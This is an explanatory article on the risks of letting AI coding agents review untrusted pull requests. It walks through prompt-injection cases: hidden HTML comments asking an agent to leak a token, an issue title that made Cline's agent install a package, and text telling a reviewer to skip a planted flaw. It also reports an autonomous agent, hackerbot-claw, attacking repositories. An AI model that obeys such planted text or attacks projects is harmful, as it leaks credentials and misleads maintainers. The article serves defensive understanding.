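# Should AI agents process outside code that nobody has checked? The developers' debate, the risks and the rules teams set

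## What happens when an AI agent reads a stranger's code

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, copy and change. Much of it is stored on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website that keeps each project, called a repository, along with the history of every change. Someone who wants to change a project they don't belong to makes a copy (a fork), edits it and opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the project. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, can then merge it or turn it down. Anyone with an account can open a pull request on a public project, so projects receive outside code from people they have not chosen to trust. Outside code here means the program text and the title, description and comments around it.

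Many projects now have an AI coding agent look at pull requests before a maintainer does. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and post or change things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made package for running their agent on GitHub. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on these agents, reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found roughly 30,300 automation files referring to Anthropic's package, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

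Developers disagree about whether AI agents should process outside code that nobody has checked. Some consider it reckless because the code can contain instructions that the agent then follows. Others think the benefit is large and the risk can be contained. Much depends on what the agent does with the code and whose machine it uses.

### From a fork to a comment

A stranger forks a small public library that parses dates, changes two files, writes a description and opens a pull request. GitHub registers this as an event and checks the project for a workflow, a script that runs automatically when a given event occurs. It then runs the workflow on a new temporary virtual machine, called a runner.

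Besides the library's files, the runner may hold secrets that let anyone who has them act on other systems. Microsoft, whose threat researchers analyzed Anthropic's package in 2026, lists cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services among the things a workflow may place there. The runner also holds the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a credential that lets the workflow act on the repository itself, with permissions that range from reading files to changing them.

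One step of the workflow starts the harness, the software around the model that feeds it text, offers it tools and enforces limits. The harness fetches the title, description, comments and diff (the list of changed lines) and puts them into a prompt with the project's own request, such as "review this change for bugs". It may also load an agent instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. This file is meant to hold the owner's guidance, but an attacker can supply one too. The harness then sends the whole prompt to the model.

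The model only returns text, which can include requests to use tools, for example to open a file or run a command. If the harness permits the tool, it carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a finished review, which the harness posts as a comment under the pull request. Some projects also let the agent edit files, create commits and open its own pull requests.

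### Reading, running and acting

People who argue about whether an agent should "process" outside code can mean very different things by the word.

Reading means that the model receives the change as text, and none of the stranger's program executes. Running means that a computer executes the stranger's program, or something the stranger can influence, which can then do whatever that computer's permissions allow. Running malicious code is dangerous with or without an AI. According to GitHub's guide for workflow authors, *Securely using pull_request_target*, downloading the code onto the runner is harmless in itself, but an ordinary install or build command afterwards can execute scripts, configuration files and dependencies that came with it. Acting means changing something that outlasts the run, such as by posting a comment, setting a label, approving or merging the change, or publishing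 a release.

In conventional automation, a programmer fixes the steps in advance. A script that reads file names and attaches a "documentation" label will never run the tests. An agent's model chooses the next step after reading the material, so what it reads can affect what it does. The agent's tools and credentials, rather than the request, limit what it can do, so an agent asked only to review code can still run it if the team has given it a command line.

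### Three places where it happens

The date library's maintainers could run the review in an automatic workflow, which starts without anyone present and uses the project's own credentials.

Maintainers could instead install a hosted review service such as CodeRabbit, which runs on the vendor's servers and reaches the repository through permissions the maintainers grant at installation. The project's workflow secrets need not be on those servers, but the service still has its own access to the repository, and the maintainers have to largely trust the vendor's isolation. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, puts both kinds of review bot in one class because both have privileges that an attacker lacks and act on text that the attacker can write.

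A maintainer may also download the branch and ask an agent on a laptop whether it looks all right. The agent then normally has the developer's own permissions, which can cover login keys, cloud accounts and unrelated private projects. OWASP equates the damage a hijacked agent can do there with that of a compromised workstation. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks the developer to approve an action before the agent performs it, but many developers switch it off. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, explains why in his talk *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025). The default mode demands constant attention, while without approvals a developer can leave the agent to work on a hard problem and go and have breakfast. Willison runs agents without approvals himself, and he also worries about doing so.

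### The two triggers

For automatic workflows, the most consequential setting is the event that starts them. GitHub offers two for pull requests, with confusingly similar names. GitHub's guide and RunsOn's *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions*, a comparison by a company that sells runners, give these rules for a pull request from a fork:

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
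|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The pull request, merged with the project's code | The project's default branch |
| Code downloaded by default | The same merged version | The default branch |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Read-only | Can write, unless the workflow restricts it |
| Other secrets | None | Repository and organization secrets |
| Approval for a first-time contributor | Required by default | Not required |

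The columns differ because of who controls the workflow file. Under `pull_request`, the stranger can rewrite it, so GitHub gives the run almost nothing worth stealing. Under `pull_request_target`, the workflow comes from the project's main line of code, so GitHub gives it access to secrets. That suits jobs like labelling, which never use the stranger's code.

A project is at risk when its workflow runs a stranger's code with access to the project's secrets, for instance because the tests need a private package registry. The developer who writes the workflow adds a line that downloads the fork's version, and the next step runs it. Security people call this a "pwn request". The stranger only has to put a malicious command in a build file and open a pull request.

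GitHub narrowed the gap in 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) made its standard download step refuse a fork's code under `pull_request_target` unless the author overrides the refusal, although fetching the same code with another command still works. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows which outsiders can start may no longer write to the main branch's cache, a store of files that later, trusted workflows reuse. Cache poisoning was part of the February 2026 attack on the coding tool Cline. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set December 2 as the date for switching the trigger off by default in public repositories, a month later than first planned. Private repositories keep it, as do public ones whose administrators have a policy allowing it. Other events can expose secrets in the same way, such as `issue_comment`,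 which fires when somebody posts a comment, and `workflow_run`, which starts a workflow when another one runs and, as GitHub (2021) described it, comes with secrets and a token that can write.

An AI reviewer needs a secret key to call its model. Under `pull_request`, a run from a fork does not get that key, so the reviewer cannot start on strangers' contributions. Isbarov and colleagues ran into this with Google's workflow and had to change its trigger to `pull_request_target` for their tests. They call that the natural configuration for a project that wants outside contributions reviewed with no human step. Automatic review therefore gives maintainers a reason to use a trigger that GitHub has been trying to move them away from.

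GitHub says `pull_request_target` is safe only if the workflow inspects the fork's code as data and never executes it. An agent that only reads the diff meets this condition, but a language model may treat what it reads as instructions. Isbarov and colleagues argue that even `pull_request` protects less well against this than against ordinary malicious code, because the agent is now the privileged party and plain sentences in the pull request can steer it.

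### Text that only the model sees

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the writer's instructions instead of its user's. In the date library, the text could be in the description, a code comment or the documentation. Willison advises assuming that anyone who can get text into the model's context controls which tools the model uses next. This is a cautious assumption for planning, since models often ignore such text.

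A maintainer who looks over the page first may see nothing wrong. People write descriptions and comments on GitHub in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and the site converts the text into the page a person reads. Markdown allows HTML comments, which are notes that don't appear on that page. Most agents receive the raw text, including these notes. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a July 2026 bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool. The report looked ordinary on the page, but its raw text contained a note telling the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy out the workflow's token.

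Deleting the hidden notes before the model sees them does help. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks of this kind against five models, and after they removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any of the instructions. However, their study only counted hidden text, and the same words in plain view, such as in a code comment, would pass through that filter. Deletion also removes legitimate notes, and most hidden notes are harmless. Projects use them in templates, to tell contributors' agents which part of a form to leave to a human, and increasingly to pass messages between their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden notes only when they come from outsiders, and keeping those from the project's members and bots.

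### Why sanitising does not work as it does for SQL

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack that works in a similar way. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by pasting the name a visitor types straight into an SQL command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add a command of their own, which the database executes.

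Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's input separately as the placeholder's value. The database never treats that value as part of the command, whatever characters it contains, so programmers don't have to guess which inputs look dangerous.

A language model has no such gap. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a database handles instructions and data by different processes, while a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. A harness can label the stranger's text as untrusted, and developers can train models to give such text less authority. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither creates an enforced boundary between instructions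 and data, and David C thinks there may never be one.

Blocking suspicious phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. It also flags harmless text. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 typical injection phrases and had 123 candidates left after setting aside review tools' output and owners' own text. Of those, 116 were false alarms, many of them coincidental wording or security discussions that quoted an attack. An agent reviewing code can't avoid instruction-like text either, because code is full of legitimate imperatives ("run the installer before testing") that it has to understand to do its job.

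David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. On this view, a team should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If that risk is unacceptable, the team should change the tools or not use a model for the task.

### The lethal trifecta

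According to Willison, an attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of these prevents the attacker from getting the agent to read a secret and send it out. Vendors have tended to fix reported cases by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, which suggests that they too found this easier than making the model immune to such attacks.

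The agent reviewing the date library has to read untrusted content, because the pull request is what it's reviewing. It also has to communicate, and its comment appears on a public page that the stranger can read. So an agent with no internet access beyond GitHub can still leak a password in its review.

That leaves private data, which here means the credentials on the runner, since the library's code is already public. Keeping them from the agent is hard because the harness itself needs at least the model's key. To protect secrets, Anthropic's package could run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with the secrets removed. But the tool for reading files worked outside the sandbox, and Microsoft's researchers used it to get the key through the text of a test pull request or issue. Anthropic blocked the route in May 2026, six days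 after the report.

The trifecta covers data theft, but an agent can do harm in other ways. If it can merge changes, an attacker may want only the merge. Microsoft therefore recommends a broader test, the Agents Rule of Two, which says that no workflow should combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change anything or communicate outwards. But the rule does not prevent an agent from writing a misleading review. Isbarov and colleagues submitted code with a planted security flaw, along with text telling the reviewer that security flaws were outside its scope, and several models wrote reviews that did not mention the flaw. An agent can fail this way without access to secrets or special tools, and a maintainer who relies on the review may then merge the code.

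## Why some developers call it reckless and others do it

In January 2026 an attacker put instructions in the title of a bug report, and an AI agent followed them. This eventually led to about 4,000 downloads of a tampered version of the coding tool Cline in February. One commenter asked "Has everyone lost their minds?" when the story reached Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in March.

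In July a far more cautious proposal also met resistance. Simon Jakobi, who maintains a widely used library for the programming language Haskell, offered to run AI reviews for the developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler. The reviews would be optional, and he would copy them onto the project's site by hand.

These discussions show the range of developers' opinions, but not how common each one is. People choose whether to comment, and only about ten took part in the GHC discussion. Finding out how many developers hold each view would take a survey.

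### The Hacker News thread

The outburst was about the settings of Cline's workflow, which anyone with a GitHub account could start by opening an issue (a bug report or request). The workflow's agent could run commands, write files and fetch web pages. Many commenters were also alarmed, and one compared the setup to giving a very gullible intern administrator rights to everything.

Another commenter, who was helping to write an employer's AI policy, had tried a similar trick at work with an angry email from a private address. The email threatened to cancel a contract unless the recipient handed over the current list of security tickets. Claude, Anthropic's model, was acting as the recipient's assistant and drafted a reply with all the details, without any warning. The reply wasn't sent only because Claude had no tool for sending mail. Both camps could cite this test, since the model fell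 for a crude trick but the missing tool made it harmless.

The first commenter had also complained, wrongly, that the agent had full rights. Someone else quoted the workflow's configuration, which showed that Cline's developers had limited the agent to reading the repository. They had added a note that even if a malicious issue misled Claude, Claude could not change code or open pull requests. It's hard to say that nobody had thought about the danger, since the developers had expected prompt injection and tried to contain it. But the case also suggests that limiting an agent's permissions is not as simple as it sounds, because this team did so and missed that the workflow could still write to a cache that the release workflow also used.

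Some commenters were building such agents anyway. One said their team had given its triage agent only the tools it needed, an approach they called very likely imperfect but better than an unconstrained agent. Another commenter doubted that any of this was worth the trouble, complaining that people now spend more time on the problems AI causes than AI could have saved them.

### The offer to GHC

GHC's developers keep their code on their own GitLab site, where pull requests are called "merge requests". In July they were already discussing a policy on language models. Simon Peyton Jones (2026), who was drafting it, hoped on July 21 that it was close to final. The draft asked reviewers to take full responsibility for each line of a review.

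Jakobi couldn't promise that without checking every finding personally, which would have defeated the purpose. Jakobi's message of July 27, *LLM-generated code review as a service* (2026), therefore presented the reviews as the output of a tool, like the warnings from a linter (a program that checks code for common mistakes). Authors could request reviews of their own pull requests, and maintainers could request them for any pull request. Jakobi would give the model only the public change and the public repository, and would post its answer unedited, with a label naming the model and the exact prompt. Nobody had to read a review or act on it. The aim was to catch problems before human reviewers spent time on them, and to merge fewer bugs.

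Zubin Duggal was "strongly opposed", partly for security reasons. Duggal argued that people build a shared understanding of a program through code review, and that whatever understanding a model has is gone when the session ends. Duggal also feared a site where bots reply to other bots, and said that a pull request queue like that of Bun, a JavaScript project that relies heavily on unsupervised agents, would remove any motivation to contribute. The security concern was prompt injection, in which hidden text in a comment or a bug report could get a model to spam the site, delete people's comments, mine bitcoin on the project's test machines or try to get malicious code into the compiler.

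Under Duggal's counter-proposal, people could still use language models to suggest fixes or prepare bug reports, but a system could post on GHC's GitLab without a human involved only if the administrators or contributors had cleared it first. Duggal also suggested two bots that could be useful after an audit. One would find the change that introduced a bug, and the other would cut the code in a bug report down to the smallest example that still fails.

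Jakobi didn't see how prompt injection affected the offer, because the model would run on Jakobi's own system. Jakobi added that GitLab accounts already needed verification and that recent models were increasingly resistant to prompt injection. Duggal disputed that claim about models and advised against letting any of them post comments, push code or start test runs by itself. Jakobi agreed with this advice, said the service needed none of those abilities, and was willing to keep it non-autonomous for a few months while people found out whether the reviews helped.

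Much of the remaining discussion was about useless bug reports. Andreas Klebinger had used Claude Opus 5 that day to search some of the compiler's code for a specific kind of bug. It flagged seven things. One was a real bug that Klebinger already knew about, and the other six were false or pointless. Klebinger sorted them out in about five minutes, but thought that someone else could easily need an hour or more. A reader who didn't know that part of the compiler might even come to understand it less well by absorbing the model's mistaken reasoning.

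Cheng Shao (2026) found AI reviews very useful in private work but still wanted them off GitLab. Shao thought an AI review that is already posted draws human reviewers towards what the model has spotted and away from larger questions, such as whether to make the change at all. Sebastian Graf replied that the project's linters and warnings are much noisier than a requested review, and that true findings are more common than false ones. A developer who signed only as Simon (2026) thought that catching even one bug before it does damage is very valuable, and that an opt-in service doesn't burden anyone else.

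Moritz Angermann's objection would apply even to a perfect model. Angermann uses language models, but wants to deal with people on GitLab. Angermann considers it disrespectful to send colleagues raw model output, and thinks the sender should read it first and pass on whatever seems worth discussing. Simon Jakobi answered that private trials seemed to have caught bugs that tests and human reviewers had missed. Jakobi accepted that the service might reduce human review, and suggested a survey after about three months to see how it had affected the project.

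They eventually compromised on where the reviews would appear. On July 30 Jakobi proposed putting them on separate pages linked from the pull request. By then Jakobi had begun building a small tool called GlaHiCo, in which one agent looks for bugs and another checks each finding. Anthropic's program for open-source developers was providing six months of model use, though Jakobi stressed that this was not an endorsement.

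Soon afterwards Jakobi announced that GlaHiCo was ready for trial runs on request. Jakobi described it as made for a "high-trust" environment and told anyone who wanted to experiment with prompt injection to do so on their own machine. The service therefore started on the assumption that its users would not attack it. That may work among colleagues, but a project that takes pull requests from strangers can't rely on it.

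### Instructions and data

Much of the opposition is based on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. One Hacker News commenter compared prompt injection to SQL injection, and another replied that prompt injection is substantially worse because only SQL injection has a reliable fix.

A good reply accepts this but looks for the boundary outside the model. In the comments on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), excors, a reader of the Linux news site, argued that a model by itself only turns text into more text, and that the danger lies in the surrounding software that turns that text into actions. That software, excors argued, would be just as vulnerable if it used `echo`, a command that repeats its input, in place of the model.

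On this view, a developer can either restrict the model's output or remove the dangerous actions from the harness. excors was pessimistic about both, arguing that attackers would always find a way to get the output they want, and that nobody wants to limit the harness because the money is in agents that work without supervision. Another reader, kleptog, thought the output could be restricted to some extent. OpenAI's models, for example, have a mode that produces only valid JSON, a structured data format.

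Restricting an agent's output helps more with some jobs than others. If a harness accepts only one of five labels from a triage agent, an attacker can get the wrong label onto an issue but can't get a package installed. A code review needs free text, so the same restriction would make it useless. The harness can still prevent the review from triggering any action, but it can't prevent an attacker from manipulating the review's content.

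Hacker News commenters also discussed a Google DeepMind design with two models. The first reads untrusted text but has no tools, while the second decides on actions without ever seeing that text. A sceptic replied that the first model could still pass false information to the second. The design can limit what an attacker achieves, but somebody still has to decide which actions may depend on the first model's output.

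### An agent that only reads

Jakobi's main defense was that the agent would only read the code, and only on Jakobi's own system. This rules out most of Duggal's examples. An agent without access to GHC's GitLab can't delete comments there, and one that can't start test runs can't use the test machines to mine bitcoin. A human also copies the result over, so hidden text can't make the agent post something by itself.

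However, some of the risk moves to the reviewer. If the agent has a command line on an ordinary laptop, an attacker whose injection succeeds can reach whatever the laptop's owner can reach. Verifying accounts helps little, since a verified account can still submit harmful code.

A service that only reads code can also end up running it as the service grows. Jakobi's list of possible extensions included inspecting the compiler's intermediate output for the changed code to look for wasted memory. Getting that output means compiling the change, and a build can execute scripts that came with it. The service would then need the same precautions as any other system that builds a stranger's code.

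The review can also mislead, as it did in Isbarov and colleagues' test, where it left out a planted flaw. Because Jakobi promised to post reviews unedited, nobody would correct such an omission before publication. This matters little if people review the change as carefully as before, but Jakobi conceded that they might not.

### Resistance in newer models

Duggal and Jakobi disagreed most directly about whether recent models resist prompt injection. Duggal argued that a harness marks its own messages to the model with tags, but text from a file or a command can contain identical tags, so the model can't be sure which are genuine. Duggal had several demonstrations and said they didn't need to be very clever. Jakobi wanted to run them against Claude Opus 5, which was reputed to be quite resistant.

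Both could be right, because a model can ignore nearly all forged tags even if it has no guaranteed way of recognizing them. Whether that is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and what a single success lets them do. An attacker who can open pull requests on thousands of projects needs only a low success rate. But a success achieves little if the agent has no secrets and can't change anything.

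Some Hacker News commenters would ignore the model's resistance to attack when judging the risk. One described the model as a black box whose behavior nobody can predict, even without an attacker, and said developers should therefore assume the worst and build limits around it. Teams that follow this advice can still choose a more resistant model, but they don't rely on its resistance.

### The platform's part in the blame

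Many people in the Hacker News thread thought the anger at AI was misdirected. They argued that GitHub gives workflows too much access by default, and that `issues`, the event that started Cline's workflow, is as dangerous as the notorious `pull_request_target` but looks harmless. One commenter traced the problem to older automation tools that companies ran internally. A company controls both its internal scripts and what goes into them, which is not true of a public project.

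Running a stranger's code was dangerous long before agents. One commenter pointed out that an attacker can poison a cache without a language model, for example through a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of the code) that the workflow runs. Someone who takes this view would fix the workflow's permissions before worrying about the agent.

But Cline's case involved no test. The attacker controlled only the title of an issue, which an ordinary triage script could have handled as plain text. The agent turned it into an installation command. When one commenter said it was basically impossible to protect against malicious instructions in unknown input, another answered that it is entirely possible if no language model is involved.

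The attack depended on both the agent's command-line access and the shared cache, so each side can point to a real cause. Maintainers can't redesign GitHub's cache, but they can remove the agent's command-line access. GitHub can protect everyone at once, as it did later in 2026 when it restricted the cache.

### Unvetted packages

Developers who object to agents reading strangers' code often install strangers' packages without reading them. npm, the main JavaScript package manager, has traditionally let packages run commands on the user's computer during installation. One Hacker News commenter admitted to not vetting every package, saying they would lose their job if they took the time. If that risk is acceptable, refusing to let an AI review a pull request seems inconsistent.

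The same commenter still considered agents much worse, because people can audit a particular version of a package, but a model is a black box that may not follow its instructions. Maintainers also choose which packages to install, whereas any stranger can send them a pull request.

A project that adds an agent is still exposed to malicious packages, and it also gives outsiders a new way to exploit that exposure. The Cline attacker injected text instructing the agent to install a package, whose installation script then ran the attacker's commands.

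Still, hardly anyone vets everything, so a lack of vetting can't be the whole objection. To use packages they didn't fully trust, several commenters switched off installation scripts for all but the few packages that need them, or installed everything inside a container that could reach only certain files. People who defend AI review generally want to restrict agents in the same way.

### The AI Now Institute's case against

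*Friendly Fire*, a brief from the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organization, makes the strongest published case against the practice. Two of the institute's researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested agents on a use that vendors often advertise, checking an untrusted open-source codebase or library for security problems. By placing instructions in the material under review, they got agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run malicious commands on the user's machine despite the agents' existing safeguards.

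This result is especially uncomfortable for careful developers because the security check itself exposes them to the attack, usually before they have decided to trust the code. Asking an agent to inspect a suspicious library may therefore be more dangerous than leaving the library alone.

AI Now recommends against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if at least one of these conditions holds:

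- The agent can execute arbitrary code.
- The agent has access to a security-critical environment, which includes the machine it runs on, configuration files, and remote services.
- An automated pipeline processes the agent's output without sanitizing it.
- The agent's output informs decisions that are critical to security or safety.

AI Now's standard is much stricter than the tests in the previous section. Willison's lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two both describe a dangerous combination of three properties, while AI Now objects to untrusted data combined with any single item on its list. An agent that has a command line in an empty sandbox, with no secrets or network connection, would pass Willison's test but fail AI Now's.

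Cline's agent clearly fails too. Jakobi's service probably also fails if its agents can reach the rest of the computer they run on. A model with no tools could pass if it ran in isolation and a person read its comments on something like documentation. But if maintainers used the same model to decide whether a change was secure, it would fail the last condition.

AI Now doesn't accept human oversight as a general way around these conditions. It also discourages the use of more restricted agents when developers work fast or under time pressure, because they may trust automated output too readily or approve requests without reading them. If a developer approves every request, an agent that needs permission for each command can still execute arbitrary code.

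The demonstration shows that the attack can work against popular agents doing the job vendors recommend them for. As a proof of concept, it can't show how often the attack would succeed across different models and settings, or how many attackers will try it. Milanov and Khlaaf also believe that nobody can fix the flaw in the model itself. They base this claim on how language models work, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre holds a similar view. Milanov and Khlaaf further believe that organizations which limit an agent's autonomy will still struggle to resolve the problem fully, but whether that is true depends on how much protection a team needs.

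The brief mainly covers national security and critical infrastructure, where even a small chance of a takeover may be unacceptable. The maintainers of a date library, however, already live with some risk from the packages they install, so they can reasonably ask how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do them before they give up AI review.

### What evidence can settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can test Jakobi's claim about newer models by measuring how often models follow planted instructions, including when attackers adapt to the models' defenses. Incident reports and searches of public repositories can show whether attackers target these agents and what they gain.

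The value of the reviews can also be measured. Klebinger's seven findings came from one run on one part of a compiler, and Jakobi's successes came from private trials, so neither is strong evidence about other projects. Better studies would compare AI findings with the bugs that people find or miss, and count the time maintainers spend on false alarms. Teams can also check whether a sandbox keeps an agent away from secrets and whether developers read permission prompts before approving them.

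Other disagreements would remain even with this evidence. Angermann would still want to hear from people, and Duggal would still see review as a way for people to learn from each other. AI Now and Jakobi could agree on an attack's success rate but disagree on whether to accept it, because a compiler's developers and a power grid's operators have different things to lose.

Tests of today's models also can't show whether someone will eventually build one that separates instructions from data. On LWN, kleptog expected somebody would. The reader josh doubted it, saying it would take a completely different architecture and nobody seemed interested in anything except adding more processors.

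## What a team gains from letting an agent review outside contributions

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by emailing a patch (a list of changed lines) to a public mailing list. An AI agent called Sashiko has reviewed these patches since March 2026. Gushchin (2026) announced in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that it covered every patch sent to the main kernel list and several other lists. Gushchin works for Google, and Sashiko first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model.

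### Bugs that people missed

Sashiko reviews a patch in eleven stages. In the first seven, the model looks for different kinds of problems, such as a flawed design, a memory leak or a security hole. In the last four, it merges duplicates, checks each finding against the code, estimates how serious it is and writes up the findings that remain as an ordinary email reply.

The Linux Foundation's documentation for Sashiko, *sashiko 0.2.5*, describes a test on the last 1,000 kernel changes labelled as fixes for earlier bugs. Sashiko found 53.6% of those bugs. Human reviewers had missed all these bugs, since they had all reached the kernel, so Sashiko's developers consider it "in some sense" already better than people.

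The test behind that comparison only includes bugs that human reviewers missed, so they score zero by design, and it doesn't measure how often Sashiko misses bugs that people catch. The result is a good reason to add Sashiko to human review, but not to replace human review with it. Sashiko also missed nearly half the bugs in the test, and it can find different ones when it reviews the same patch again, so a review that finds no bugs is weak evidence that the patch has none.

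### False alarms

Sashiko's developers estimate that its rate of false alarms is well within 20%, based on a limited number of reviews they checked by hand. They say most of the doubtful findings were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, soon proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that other maintainers objected, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes. According to Exelbierd's *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs, and Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment.

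The hit rate per review can be much higher than the hit rate per comment. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with five comments each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug. The hit rate per review is 60%, but only 6 of the 50 comments are about real bugs, and the contributors have to read all 50.

Even correct comments can be a nuisance. Sashiko's instructions require the model to read the code around a patch, so Exelbierd wondered whether patch authors were getting comments about old bugs in code they had merely touched. If nobody fixes such a bug, every later patch nearby could trigger the same comment.

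Developers also disagree about how much false alarms matter. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on LWN, pbonzini (2026) wrote that most of the developers with whom pbonzini had discussed the tool found its false alarm rate acceptable. The comment argued that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but people call them questions. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of pbonzini's own patch series, including a few small bugs. In a reply under the same title, pm215 (2026) wrote that a human reviewer at least learns something when an author explains why the code is right, while a tool's false alarm is "pure loss". Too many false alarms also lead people to ignore the tool's real findings.

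### Who pays

Google donated the computing time for Sashiko. In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) expected such donations to end at some point and hoped that kernel developers would still be able to do their own reviews by then.

In July Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, responded to a dispute over Sashiko by saying that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects", as Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. Other sponsors have so far come forward, and by August the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski had announced a budget for using Meta's models. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings. This should reduce the time people waste on false alarms, but it multiplies the cost of the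 models, and most projects can't count on a sponsor to pay for it.

Somebody also has to check the agent's findings. Under Morton's rule, the patch's author would mostly do this, which spares the maintainers, who are usually busier. But a newcomer may not be able to tell false alarms from real bugs and might "fix" code that was correct. The GHC proposal avoided this by not requiring anyone to respond, though a real bug can then go unnoticed if nobody reads the review.

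### Reviewers' time

Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited how fast large open-source projects develop. If so, saving reviewers' time could be even more valuable than finding extra bugs.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), shows little sign of such a saving. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Developers said AI review helped with quality and speed. Yet those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't use it.

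This doesn't prove that AI review saves no time, because the most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try it. The developers were also mostly reviewing colleagues' code, and AI had increased the amount of that code. A public project may see the same increase in code from people it doesn't know.

AI seems to change what reviewers spend their time on. Of the 322 developers who answered this part of the survey, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level concerns such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said this was because AI dealt with the small problems first. But 50% found code review less useful than before for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed. This fits the worry Zubin Duggal raised at GHC that people would learn less from each other.

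Newman and colleagues recommend that authors get an AI review before they submit a pull request. When the contribution comes from outside, the stranger's own agent reads the code on the stranger's machine. The maintainers can't trust the result, but they may receive a better pull request without exposing anything.

### A guard for pull requests

Sashiko mainly looks for honest mistakes, while Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses language models to look for deliberate attacks. Datadog's system, BewAIre, screens nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, only dozens of which come from outside the company.

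*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how BewAIre reviews code changes. When someone opens a pull request or pushes new code, BewAIre extracts the changed lines and adds some context. Language models then classify the change in two stages as benign or malicious and give their reasons. BewAIre sends malicious verdicts to Datadog's security monitoring system, which alerts the people on the incident response team, who handle the case from there. An attacker who fools BewAIre avoids the alert but still needs someone to approve the change.

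Datadog reports that BewAIre was more than 99.3% accurate on a test set of hundreds of pull requests. That figure overstates how well it detects malicious changes, because a system that labels every change harmless will also be highly accurate if nearly all of them are. Balanced accuracy, which gives the malicious and benign groups equal weight, was above 93.5%, so BewAIre caught at least 87% of the malicious changes.

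Datadog also reports a false positive rate of 0.03%. At nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, that would be about three false alarms, few enough for a security team to investigate each one. At that volume, a tool with Sashiko's false positive rate would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

### hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking open-source projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Hamsen and colleagues counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between February 27 and March 2. InfoQ (2026), which dates the campaign to February 21–28, counted seven targets and reported that the attacker ran code in five of them.

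On February 27, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request in one of Datadog's repositories with a command hidden in a file name. A workflow there pasted the names of changed files into a script, and the runner executed the command. The workflow used no AI, and the flaw was an ordinary programming mistake.

The command ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened, but failed. BewAIre raised an alert 16 seconds later. Eighteen minutes after the first attempt, hackerbot-claw opened a second pull request, which BewAIre also flagged. This time the command worked, and the attacker then pushed a new branch and a harmless commit to the repository.

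BewAIre detected both attacks but didn't stop them. Datadog's other safeguards contained the damage. The workflow's token could write to the repository, but company-wide rules kept it from changing the main branch or the tags that mark releases, and from creating or approving pull requests. No critical secrets were within reach.

The alert was still valuable. Datadog's staff found the vulnerable workflow and merged a fix the same day, while the security company StepSecurity did not publicly identify the campaign until March 1. If the alert had automatically paused the repository's workflows, it might have prevented the second attempt, but BewAIre's false alarms would then cause some interruptions.

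Other projects fared worse. According to StepSecurity, a `pull_request_target` workflow at awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, ran a script from the attacker's fork, and the script stole a token. The attacker did the most damage to Trivy, a security scanner. SC Media reports that the attacker deleted many of Trivy's older releases and that a malicious file appeared under its name in OpenVSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions.

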